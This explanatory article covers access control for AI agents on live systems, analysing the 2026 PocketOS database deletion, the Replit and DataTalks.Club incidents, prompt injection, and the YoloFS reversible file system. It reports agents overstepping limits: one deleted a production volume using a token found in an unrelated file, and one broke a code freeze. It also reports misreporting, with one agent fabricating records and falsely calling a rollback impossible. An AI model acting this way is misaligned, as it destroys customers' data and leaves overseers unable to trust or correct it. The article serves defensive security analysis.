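# Security of mission robots and research agents with access to production systems

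## How an agent comes to act on a live system

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions step by step and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a database client, a cloud provider's programming interface or the drive system of a robot. Companies, research laboratories and space agencies now connect agents to production systems, the live systems that customers or operations depend on. These agents delete storage, change server settings, run experiments on shared computers and plan routes for rovers. Securing them is largely a matter of access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. Access control is decades old, but agents add a requester that composes its requests as it works, using text that may come from anywhere, and that sometimes has permission to change the rules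 that restrict it.

The number of tools available to agents has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count covers only public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of those tools make changes rather than only look up information.

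### A deletion, step by step

The following case is invented but plausible, since a coding agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS in April 2026. An engineer at a web shop asks an agent to free disk space in staging, the copy of the shop's systems where engineers test changes before releasing them to customers. Staging and production share one cloud account, and both store their data on virtual disks called volumes.

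The software around the model, often called the runtime, assembles a long text. It contains standing instructions from the company, the engineer's request, a description of each available tool, and the results of any steps the agent has already taken. The model reads this and generates more text. Some of it may be prose about which disks look idle. Some of it is a tool call, a structured request in a format that the runtime can parse:

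`delete_volume(volume_id = "vol-0417")`

The tool call is only a proposal, and nothing on disk has changed yet. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime built on this separation, in which the model proposes actions and the host application decides which to execute. Any runtime will confirm that the tool exists and that the argument has the right form. Further checks depend on how the runtime is configured. It may compare the call with a list of permitted operations, hold it until a person approves, or pass it on without further checks.

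Next the runtime attaches a credential, which is a key, token or role that the cloud service accepts as proof of who is making the request. The model does not need to read it. Bhushan (2026), who designs authorisation systems for companies, recommends in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that long-lived keys be kept away from the model and that a separate broker add a short-lived credential after a policy check has accepted the call. This separation fails if the agent can open the file that holds the key.

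The request now reaches the cloud service, which first authenticates it by establishing that the credential belongs to an account named, say, "platform-maintenance". The service then decides whether to authorise the request. It looks up the account's roles, which are named bundles of permissions, and checks the authorisation policy, the rules that state which identity may perform which operation on which resource. An enforcement point is the place where software makes this comparison and allows or refuses a request. In this case, the policy lets platform-maintenance delete any volume in the account. The service deletes vol-0417 and returns a confirmation, the runtime adds the confirmation to the model's text, and the loop starts again.

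Vol-0417 held the shop's live orders.

| Party | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The purpose: free space in staging | The individual call, unless the runtime shows it for approval |
| Model | The request, the tool descriptions, earlier results | Knowledge of the disk's contents beyond labels and listings |
| Runtime | The call, the session's history, the credential | The engineer's intention, except as a piece of text |
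| Cloud service | A valid credential, an operation, a volume number | The task, the prompt, the reason for the call |

Surapani and colleagues explain that a service using simple keys is designed to accept a key from whoever holds it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked runtime. More elaborate tokens carry a scope, but a scope such as "may send email" doesn't specify a recipient or a task. Logs often don't show whether a person or a program made the request. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations said they could not clearly distinguish AI agent activity from human activity.

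### Permitted by the credential, authorised by nobody

The credential allowed the agent to delete every volume in the account, but the engineer had authorised it to delete only unused volumes in staging. Software enforces the credential's limits, while the engineer's narrower limits exist only as a sentence in a prompt. Three things can lead an agent to take an action that the credential allows but the engineer did not authorise.

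An agent can act on a live system by mistake. For example, it could misread a label, mistake the live volume vol-0417 for a leftover test disk and delete it, much as a tired engineer might.

An agent can also obey instructions that an outsider has planted in something it reads. This is called prompt injection, and it works because the model receives both its orders and the material it reads as text through the same channel, with no reliable boundary between them. Surapani and colleagues trace an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a line requesting a payment. The agent hands the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the restriction that the job was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, although the attacker has only sent an email. Security researchers have long used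 the term "confused deputy" for a program that has its own authority and is tricked into using it for someone who has none. On this view, the damage depends mainly on how much authority the agent has when it reads the planted text, and little on how clever the text is. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may also store the instruction and act on it weeks later.

In overreach, the agent pursues the task it was given by means that nobody authorised. Suppose the engineer asked the agent to free 200 gigabytes, but the unused staging disks come to only 120. The agent makes up the difference by deleting the volumes that hold last month's staging backups. It has identified the backups correctly, no outsider has interfered, and the deletion serves the request as written. Bhushan divides overreach into authority failures, in which the agent uses access it already has for something beyond its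 task, and containment failures, in which it defeats security controls to gain more access.

In the cloud service's log a mistake, an injection and an authority failure can all leave the same line: valid credential, permitted operation, success.

### Least privilege, and who may change the rules

The standard remedy is to restrict what the credential permits. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting shared computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main argument was that this limits the damage from accident or error, so the principle is useful even when no program is malicious.

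For the web shop, least privilege might mean a role that can delete only volumes with a staging tag and that expires after an hour. If the tags were correct, the service would then have refused to delete vol-0417, whether a misread label or a planted instruction prompted the call. It would still have let the agent delete the staging backups, because they carry the staging tag and the rule doesn't check whether they are unused. Surapani and colleagues note that agents are useful because they are flexible, which tempts developers to grant them a wide set of tools and credentials at the start. The researchers would limit access at several levels: which tools the agent can find, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the agent may pass, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent inherits.

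Two more of the 1975 principles apply directly to agents. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during maintenance and recovery. Fail-safe defaults requires refusing any access that no rule explicitly permits. This makes errors easier to notice, because a mistake in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal that somebody complains about, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that may go unnoticed for a long time.

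None of this helps if the agent can edit the list. Saltzer and Schroeder asked about an imaginary user, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may change the specification of who has access, whether O'Hara may change the specification of who may change it, and so on. An agent requires the same checks. In a cloud account, the policy is itself a resource, and an identity with the right role can edit it through much the same interface that deletes disks. If platform-maintenance may edit roles, the agent can make a call to remove the staging-only restriction. Policy write access is the right to change an authorisation policy, either directly or through something that determines it.

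The paper also describes how hardware designers dealt with this. A register in the processor protected users from one another by fixing which stretch of memory a program could use. Any program able to load that register could have given itself the rest of the machine, so the processor protected the register too, accepting new values only from a supervisor program running in a privileged state.

### Why a sentence in the prompt is not a limit

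The web shop could have told the agent never to delete a production volume. Such an instruction makes a forbidden call less likely, and developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above text from third parties. But the model receives the instruction as text, alongside the engineer's request and whatever the agent has read, and no component checks the finished call against the instruction and blocks it if it is forbidden.

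A prompt instruction that only makes a violation less likely can be a poor guarantee for an agent that runs all day. Suppose a model disregards the instruction in 1% of the situations where it matters, and meets 200 such situations in a year. If the situations are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The numbers are invented and real lapses are not independent, but an attacker who can retry raises the risk, and one success is enough when the operation cannot be undone. Surapani and colleagues add that nobody can formally verify a model's compliance against every hostile input, and that a prompt leaves no record of a decision to allow or refuse. They also note that training rewards a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted, and that models sometimes learn to satisfy the stand-in while defeating its purpose. This is a reason to enforce the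 boundary outside the trained model.

An outside check also has weaknesses. It can act only on the information it receives, and Surapani and colleagues find a regular trade-off in where engineers place it. A check close to the model can use the task and the history, but a call that takes another path can bypass it. A check at the service is hard to avoid, but it typically receives little more than the name of the credential holder. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers. Somebody also has to write the rules, whether in a dedicated policy language such as Cedar or in a plain list, and work out beforehand what a new agent will need. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, that organisations tend to put this off until they understand the agent better, and that they rarely reach that point.

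### Research agents and robots

A research agent, which runs experiments, evaluations or information searches with little human direction, goes through the same loop. Its tool calls start jobs on a computing cluster, fetch pages or read result files. The main difference is that it may make hundreds of calls before a person looks at anything. Other people usually use the same cluster for their own work.

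A mission robot receives a goal, such as a patrol or a drive to a site, and works towards it without step-by-step commands. The model proposes a waypoint or route, the runtime passes it to a controller, and the controller turns it into motor commands. A valid credential shows that the robot is authorised to move, but not that the ground will bear its wheels or that nobody is standing in the way. A movement also takes time, so a check that was correct at the start can be out of date halfway through. If the movement causes damage, there is no backup to restore. Refusing a command is the safe default for a disk, but it is less dependable for a moving machine, because a vehicle that follows its safety rule and stops on a level crossing is still in danger.

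### How many organisations let agents act alone

The most detailed recent figures come from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, published in autumn 2026 by Illumio, which sells tools for dividing networks into isolated segments. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* that 70% of organisations let AI take decisions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 49% can fully see and audit every action an agent takes. According to Zorz, 84% answered yes to the looser question of whether they have visibility into how AI systems reach data and systems.

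The 70% figure counts organisations that have dropped a human sign-off somewhere, possibly on something trivial, so the share that lets agents act autonomously in production may be lower. That share is at least roughly 26% of the whole sample, since 56% were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year before, and 47% of that group permitted autonomous AI actions in production.

Other surveys found weaker oversight. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* covers a study by Salt Labs, part of the vendor Salt Security, with more than 380 respondents. Only 12.5% could consistently trace an agent's complete path from first instruction to outcome, and 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that misbehaved in production. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* summarises research by the analyst firm EMA and the vendor Cequence, in which 34% of organisations evaluated an agent's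 authorisation when it attempted an action. Most of the others relied on periodic reviews or on permissions set once. All three vendors sell remedies for the problem they measured, and the respondents were describing their own organisations, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Much of the gap between 49% and 12.5% is probably due to the wording of the questions, since recording each action is easier than linking the actions into one chain.

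In Illumio's survey, 29% of respondents were comfortable with letting AI deploy code changes without supervision, and 26% with letting it grant or revoke access permissions unsupervised.

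## A coding agent deletes a company's database: PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider, and wrote code in Cursor, an editor with a built-in coding agent. On a Friday afternoon in April 2026, the agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database with a single request to Railway. Jer Crane, the founder, published a long account the next day, and Railway later published its own. Cursor seems not to have published one. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway had recovered the data (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

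### The event in order

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes an agent working on a routine task in staging. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, which usually means that a service has rejected the key it received. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then used the token to send a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's programming interface (API), which deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside it, so the backups were deleted too. Crane says this took nine seconds.

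Railway's account gives the same sequence of events. Abdelwahab, who works in developer relations at Railway, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the API handled the request as it would have handled one from a deployment script. Neither he nor Crane explains how an agent working in staging came to name a production volume. It may have misread a list of volumes, or the two environments may have shared one. Clearer labels would help prevent a misreading, but a shared volume would need to be split in two.

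Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, and Cooper replied that such a deletion should not be possible. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored its most recent usable backup, which was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories from Stripe, a payment processor. Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

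### The date and the recovery

Crane's post shows that the deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026, although some reports give 25 April. He writes that it happened on a Friday afternoon, that he was writing on the following Saturday, and that 23 April was the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor*, a page listing incidents that involve the editor, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also give 24 April. The later date probably comes from the date of the post, which *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) gives as 25 April. One news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database combines the two dates as "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday.

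When Crane wrote his post, Railway had gone more than 30 hours without telling him whether it could recover anything, and he counted three months of reservations and sign-ups as lost. According to Leib, Crane announced on Sunday 26 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reproduces a similar message from him dated 27 April, and time zones could explain the difference. Cooper told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes from when he and Crane connected, but PocketOS waited about two days from the deletion.

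Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Crane has confirmed the recovery. Articles that describe three months of records as permanently gone reflect the situation on Saturday, before the recovery. The lasting harm was the disruption, the manual work and any losses at the rental firms' counters.

### What the token was for

Crane says he created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that customers attach to a service. Abdelwahab says the token was account-scoped, with the widest access Railway offers. These statements can both be true, because a token can allow more than the task it was created for. Crane adds that nothing on the screen where he created the token warned him that it could do more than manage domains.

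But he goes too far in claiming that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each one gave full control. Railway's *Public API* lists an account token for everything its owner can reach, a workspace token for one team's workspace, and a project token for a single environment in one project. Outside applications can also use OAuth to act with permissions that a user has granted. A reply in *API key with restricted scope?*, a forum thread pascal started about two years earlier, had already confirmed that project keys worked with the API. Abdelwahab concedes that the right choice was not obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

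Crane's complaint is still valid in one respect. The three dashboard tokens differ in where they work, and Railway mentions no limit on which operations they allow when it describes them. Customers' domains normally point at production, so a token for managing them has to work there. If a project token permits every operation inside its environment, as Crane's description implies, then a correctly chosen production token could also have deleted the production volume. A project token for staging would have prevented the deletion, but it could not have done the job Crane made the token for. Crane needed a token limited by operation, such as one that could edit domains and do nothing else.

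### Five checks and who controlled them

| Check | Position on 24 April | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Token scope | An account-wide token, made for domain changes | Railway designed the token types and the creation screen; PocketOS created the token |
| Separation of environments | Work in staging, with a token valid in production on the same machine | PocketOS chose where to keep the token; Railway offered tokens that span environments |
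| Confirmation | None at the API; Cursor's approval setting at PocketOS is not public | Railway for the API; Cursor for the default in the editor, which users can relax |
| Backup location | Inside the volume that the backups protected | Railway; PocketOS could have exported copies elsewhere |
| Permission to use found credentials | No known technical bar, only general rules in the prompt | Cursor for what the agent could read and send; PocketOS for its rules and files |

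Railway offered separate environments, and the agent's task was in staging. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* obscures this by faulting PocketOS for using the agent against live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a test environment. The separation failed on the developer's machine, where the agent could reach a token for the whole account. Railway also lets administrators restrict an environment so that other team members cannot view its settings, but an account token has all of its owner's access.

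In a May 2026 copy of its documentation, Cursor states that terminal commands need the user's approval by default, that users can turn on automatic approval, and that they should never use the "Run Everything" mode. Crane doesn't say which setting PocketOS used. If it was the default, somebody approved the command that deleted the database, perhaps without reading it. If automatic approval was on, PocketOS had given up that check for speed. How fair his criticism of Cursor is depends partly on which setting was on, and only the session's log or his own account could establish that.

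Crane wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would not meet his condition, because an agent that can compose the deletion request can also fill in the name. A text message to a person's phone would meet it, and so would email if the agent cannot open the mailbox. Requiring a second employee to approve the deletion would be stricter.

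For access control, the most important step was the agent's use of a credential it had found. A new employee who finds a colleague's key generally understands that they are not authorised to use it, but a coding agent has no equivalent rule unless somebody builds one. Railway's API could not supply that rule because it checks only the token. The editor, Cursor, was better placed to do so. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes an optional mode in which commands could read the user's files but needed approval to reach the network. In that mode the agent could still have found the token, but it would have needed a person's consent to send it to Railway. It is unknown whether PocketOS had the sandbox switched on.

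No authorisation policy changed during those nine seconds. When the agent met a limit on the credential for its task, it used a stronger one, and so gained new rights without write access to any policy. Agents can therefore still gain rights at a company that protects its policy from them but leaves powerful tokens in readable files. The case doesn't fit neatly into Bhushan's division between authority failures and containment failures, because the token was within the agent's reach but nobody had issued it to the agent.

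### How the backups lost three months

A recovery point is the moment to which a company can restore its data after a loss. When data is deleted, the company loses everything recorded between the newest surviving copy and the deletion. Railway's *Backups* lists the schedules available to customers, and the table shows how much a customer would lose under each if its copies survived. The averages assume that the deletion happens at a random moment between two backups.

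| Newest surviving copy | Most data lost | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Daily backup | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Weekly backup | 7 days | 3.5 days |
| Monthly backup | 30 days | 15 days |
| The copy PocketOS fell back on | about 90 days | |

PocketOS has not published its backup schedule. If it took daily backups, the newest backup it could restore before the deletion was at most a day old. After the deletion, the newest one was about three months old. A rental firm that takes 20 bookings a day (an invented figure) would lose up to 20 bookings by restoring the first backup and about 1,800 by restoring the second.

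Taking more backups would not have helped, because Railway stored them in the volume they protected. Railway keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89, so a customer who chose all three schedules would hold about 13 copies at any time, and would lose them all if the volume was lost. The copies were useful for recovering from a mistake inside the database, such as a bad update that someone notices the next morning.

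Railway had disclosed this on the same page, which warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. A customer, tlonny, had also raised the danger on Railway's forum well before April 2026, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. In its guide for the database system Postgres, Railway now says that backups guard against data mistakes and that logical dumps protect against deletion of the volume. A logical dump exports the database's contents to a file, which the customer can store with another provider. A nightly dump kept outside Railway would have limited PocketOS's loss to a day of data, whatever the agent did with that token.

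PocketOS recovered its data from copies that it could not see. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The API call had also deleted the entries for the backups, so they looked unavailable on the customer's screen. A customer cannot plan around copies of unknown age that the provider may take days to find, so Crane asks providers to publish how quickly they promise to restore data.

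### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. In a reply that made the story famous, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive action without being asked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record".

The model's admission is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model wrote it afterward, in answer to a question that implied a fault, and presumably with the earlier steps and the standing rules still in its input. A language model can produce a plausible admission from such material whether or not that admission is accurate about the cause, and it has no separate record of its motives to consult. Live Science makes a similar point and adds that agents tend to produce text that pleases the user.

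The agent's reply opens with an instruction never to guess, which the agent admits to breaking, and then quotes a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the second rule did not literally cover the deletion, and the two quotations do not fully support the phrase "every principle". The agent's explanation that it guessed the deletion would stay within staging is plausible and might explain why it chose that volume, but not why it deleted anything. The reply, as Crane reproduces it, also never mentions the token that the agent took from an unrelated file, which made the deletion possible.

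The model probably had a warning about destructive operations in its input and issued the call anyway, since Crane says the rules cited in its reply match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. To find the cause, an investigator would want the session's log to see which files the agent opened, what text it generated before the call, where it got the volume's identifier, and whether anyone approved the command. Repeating the situation many times, with and without access to the token, would show how often the model behaves this way. Crane's post includes the call and the "confession" but not a full log or such a test.

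### Platforms or customer

Crane blames the deletion on two companies, Cursor and Railway, that advertised safety to their customers. He had paid for what he considered the best model available and written explicit safety rules into the project, so nobody could say he should have bought something better. He contrasts Cursor's advertised "Destructive Guardrails" with its earlier failures. In December 2025, a user told the agent not to run anything, and it acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to read-only work until the user approves a plan. He criticizes Railway for promoting a new way to connect agents to its platform on 23 April while its API would still destroy a production volume on one unconfirmed request. He concludes that a system prompt is only advisory, and that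 safety rules should be enforced in the API, the token system and the code that carries out deletions.

Many readers blamed Crane. TechCentral.ie quotes a reader who found the post "a scathing indictment of AI and also 100% this guy's fault", and judges the verdict harsh but not entirely wrong. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software blunders, criticizes Railway for its all-powerful tokens and PocketOS for storing one with its code. (Crane says only that the token was in an unrelated file, and Abdelwahab says only that it was on the user's machine.) On this view, a company that runs an agent on a machine with a live token has given the agent that token, even if the prompt forbids using it. PocketOS also had no recent copy of its customers' data outside a single provider.

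The dispute is largely about what PocketOS could have known. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do, and Railway's admission about its creation screen supports him. But the documentation described both the token types and what would happen to the backups, and it is fair to expect a company that holds other firms' bookings to read it. The customer is not entirely to blame, because Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours while its API did not. Crane is also wrong to use the word "inevitable", since PocketOS could have kept the key off that machine. Either company alone could have prevented the disaster, but Railway's fix protects every customer, including those who never read the documentation, which is a good reason to expect more of the provider.

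### What Railway and Cursor changed

Within days, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, that volume deletions through the API now take effect only after 48 hours and can be undone until then. It gave the PocketOS deletion as the reason. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well, and promises to review how customers choose tokens. In later guidance for connecting to its API, Railway tells developers to use the narrowest token their task requires. Railway also listed among its releases of 15 May point-in-time recovery for Postgres, which replays a log of changes to restore a database to a chosen moment.

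Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's newer connection for AI tools, which issues short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects it can reach, and offers a fixed set of operations. He claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The claim is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a permitted operation or avoid the connection entirely. The agent at PocketOS did not use it, and as long as the general API accepts long-lived account tokens, any agent that finds one can bypass the connection.

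The delay also covers less than some customers assumed. On 7 May, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* accidentally replacing a Postgres volume. According to the reply, a deleted volume has the 48-hour grace period, but a wiped one apparently does not. Another customer, docrocket-mad, lost bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database, and asked in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. A respondent answered that the volume was intact and that Railway could not reverse individual database commands. An agent with a database password can run such a command as easily as a person can.

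Cursor's next relevant change was Auto-review, a run mode introduced in version 3.6, which the blog VibeCodeHQ dates to 29 May. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, tool calls on the user's list of permitted operations run immediately, calls that can work in the sandbox run there, and a second model reviews the rest. The reviewing model can allow the call, have the agent try another approach, or ask the user. Cursor presents the mode as a way to work longer with fewer approval prompts, and has published nothing that ties it to PocketOS. Its *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* does acknowledge that agents on a developer's machine often run near credentials and have access to production systems. Cursor's documentation warns that Auto-review is not a security boundary, since the reviewing model can allow a call that the user would have blocked. The new guardrails announced that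 week, which Leib credits to Cursor, were Railway's.

### Replit, DataTalks.Club and a later report

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS incident, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. The agent did this during a code freeze, Lemkin's instruction to change nothing. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin also reported that the agent had fabricated data, including records of people who did not exist.

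The freeze was only text in a conversation, like PocketOS's project rules. The agent's explanations were unreliable here too. It told Lemkin he could not roll the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

Replit supplied the agent, the hosting and the database, so responsibility was less divided than at PocketOS. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, simpler restoration from backups, and a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change anything. The separation is the strongest of these measures because it removes the agent's access to live data during development, even if the agent ignores instructions. It would have helped PocketOS less, because the environments there were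 already separate and the agent crossed between them with a token it had found.

In March 2026, Alexey Grigorev described how DataTalks.Club, the online course provider he founded, lost its production database. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, he was building a new website on the same infrastructure as the live course platform. His agent, Claude Code, created duplicate resources by mistake and then deleted the live database while trying to remove them. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev had paid for a higher level of support. Because the two projects shared infrastructure, the agent didn't need a stray token to reach the live database.

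Another report, from July 2026, describes the loss of a database hosted by the database provider Supabase. It is best treated as a single, unconfirmed account.

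## Making an agent's changes reversible: the YoloFS file system

After the PocketOS loss, Railway kept accepting deletions from agents but made them reversible for 48 hours. Some researchers now apply the same idea to almost everything an agent does to a computer's files. They assume the agent will sometimes be wrong, so they let it work but keep the old state until a person has seen the result. Unlike least privilege, which requires somebody to work out in advance which operations are dangerous, reversibility also covers mistakes that nobody predicted, provided somebody notices them in time.

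Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Iowa State University built YoloFS, a file system for Linux, on this assumption and described it in April 2026. The name comes from "YOLO mode", slang for letting an agent run without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a collection of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 158 of which described confirmed harm. Among the reports of incidents or demonstrated attacks that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. Among those that showed how the agent reacted, 68% involved an agent that carried on as if nothing had happened. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so these percentages don't describe agent use in general.

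### Staging

YoloFS sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary file system. It appears as the whole disk to every command the agent runs and to any program those commands start. Suppose a build script rewrites `config.json`, deletes `notes.txt` and renames a large data file.

1. When the script opens `config.json` for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and sends the script's changes to the copy.
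2. When the script deletes `notes.txt`, YoloFS records that nothing exists at that path any more, but leaves the real file where it is.
3. When the script renames the data file, YoloFS records that the new name refers to the old file. It doesn't copy the contents.

An in-memory table called the override tree links each changed path to its current version, and a journal on disk lists the changes in order. The agent sees the rewritten `config.json` and no `notes.txt`, so it can continue with the next step, while the real files stay unchanged.

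At the end of the session, the user reviews the net changes and either commits them, which applies them to the real files, or aborts, which discards them. The agent cannot commit or abort. The kernel, the core of the operating system, recognises programs running inside YoloFS and rejects their requests to commit.

### Snapshots

With staging alone, it would be hard to undo one bad command without discarding the whole session. YoloFS therefore takes a snapshot after each command by default and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the build script has deleted source files, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try something else. Zhong and colleagues call this "travel".

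YoloFS erases nothing when an agent returns to an earlier state. If the agent runs commands A, B and C and then returns to the state after A, the changes from B and C disappear from its view but stay in the journal. The user can inspect them there, and the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake. YoloFS's *Design and implementation* explains that file systems such as ZFS discard everything after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong. Git offers even less protection because it tracks only selected files in one repository and keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

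### Progressive permission

Snapshots cannot undo a program's reading of a secret, so YoloFS checks sensitive accesses before they happen. Each rule gives a path one of five policies: allow, read-only, deny, ask, or "write-ask", which allows reads but prompts the user before a write. The rule covers everything beneath that path unless a more specific rule overrides it. When a program tries to access a path marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can answer for that access only or save the answer as a rule. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses the access.

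This arrangement lets users build up a policy as they go, which suits agents whose needs are hard to predict. The rules apply to the file itself, whichever command tries to open it. Many existing filters instead examine the text of a command, and Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports of such filters missing a command's actual effect.

YoloFS accepts rule changes only from the user, so the agent cannot change the rules while it runs. A configuration file in the project holds the rules for later sessions, and it needs the same protection. If an agent could edit the file and the user committed the edit without noticing, the next session would start with rules written by the agent.

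At PocketOS, YoloFS could have helped only through an "ask" rule on the file that held the token, which would have required the agent to get permission before reading it. YoloFS could not have staged the deletion, because the deletion did not touch any local files.

### The tests

Zhong and colleagues designed 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deletes documentation. In another, a packaging command deletes the source code. Three tasks used a readable script, five hid the damage behind one or more further scripts, and three used compiled programs without source code. The researchers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with and without YoloFS, and didn't tell it to look for damage.

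Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and consulted the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored the previous snapshot in 8 tasks and accepted the changes in the other three. In one of these, a deployment script had copied the source folder elsewhere and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment behaviour. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

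Eight out of 11 is 73%, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 94%. That interval assumes a random sample of tasks, and the researchers wrote these for the test. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. A real build may change thousands of files, and the agent would have to find one bad deletion in a long list. The test does show that an agent can use information about a command's effects to correct itself without prompting. Staging also kept the real files intact in all 11 tasks, a result that follows from the design and depends much less on the sample. No human reviewers took part, so the test didn't measure how often users would have caught the remaining three. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had let the agent's actions through without review, and they may pay no more attention to a long list of changes at the end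 of a session.

The second test measured how often the agent interrupts its user. It used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, inside or outside the project folder. A program simulated the user and always chose "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again".

| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
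| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot (GitHub) | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 75% | 2.2 |

The difference between 99% and 98% amounts to about one task. Interactions fell more, from roughly 100 over the whole test to 45. Most of that drop came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS never prompted the user and Claude Code on its own did so 0.8 times per task. Codex interrupted the user as rarely as YoloFS did, by running commands in a sandbox first. Since the simulated user approved everything, the test doesn't measure whether people make better decisions when they see a path instead of a command.

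### Two-stage deletion in a cloud service

A cloud service can separate proposing a deletion from carrying it out, much as YoloFS separates staging changes from committing them. The web shop's agent mistook vol-0417, the volume with the live orders, for a leftover test disk. With this separation, the agent would have its own identity, cleanup-agent, which could only mark volumes for deletion. A second identity, purge-job, would destroy marked volumes after seven days.

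On Monday at 10:00 the agent marks vol-0417. The service disconnects the volume, records the time and alerts the engineers. The shop stops taking orders. At 10:20 an engineer cancels the mark and reconnects the volume with its data intact. The shop has lost 20 minutes of business, so even a reversible action can do harm until somebody reverses it. If nobody had responded, purge-job would have destroyed the volume the following Monday at 10:00.

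The protection depends on what else cleanup-agent may do:

| Rights of cleanup-agent | Shortest route to permanent loss | Time left for a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | Mark the volume and wait | 7 days |
| Mark and purge | Mark the volume, then purge it | Seconds |
| Mark and change the delay | Set the delay to zero, then mark the volume | Until purge-job next runs |
| Mark and edit roles | Grant itself the right to purge, then use it | Seconds |

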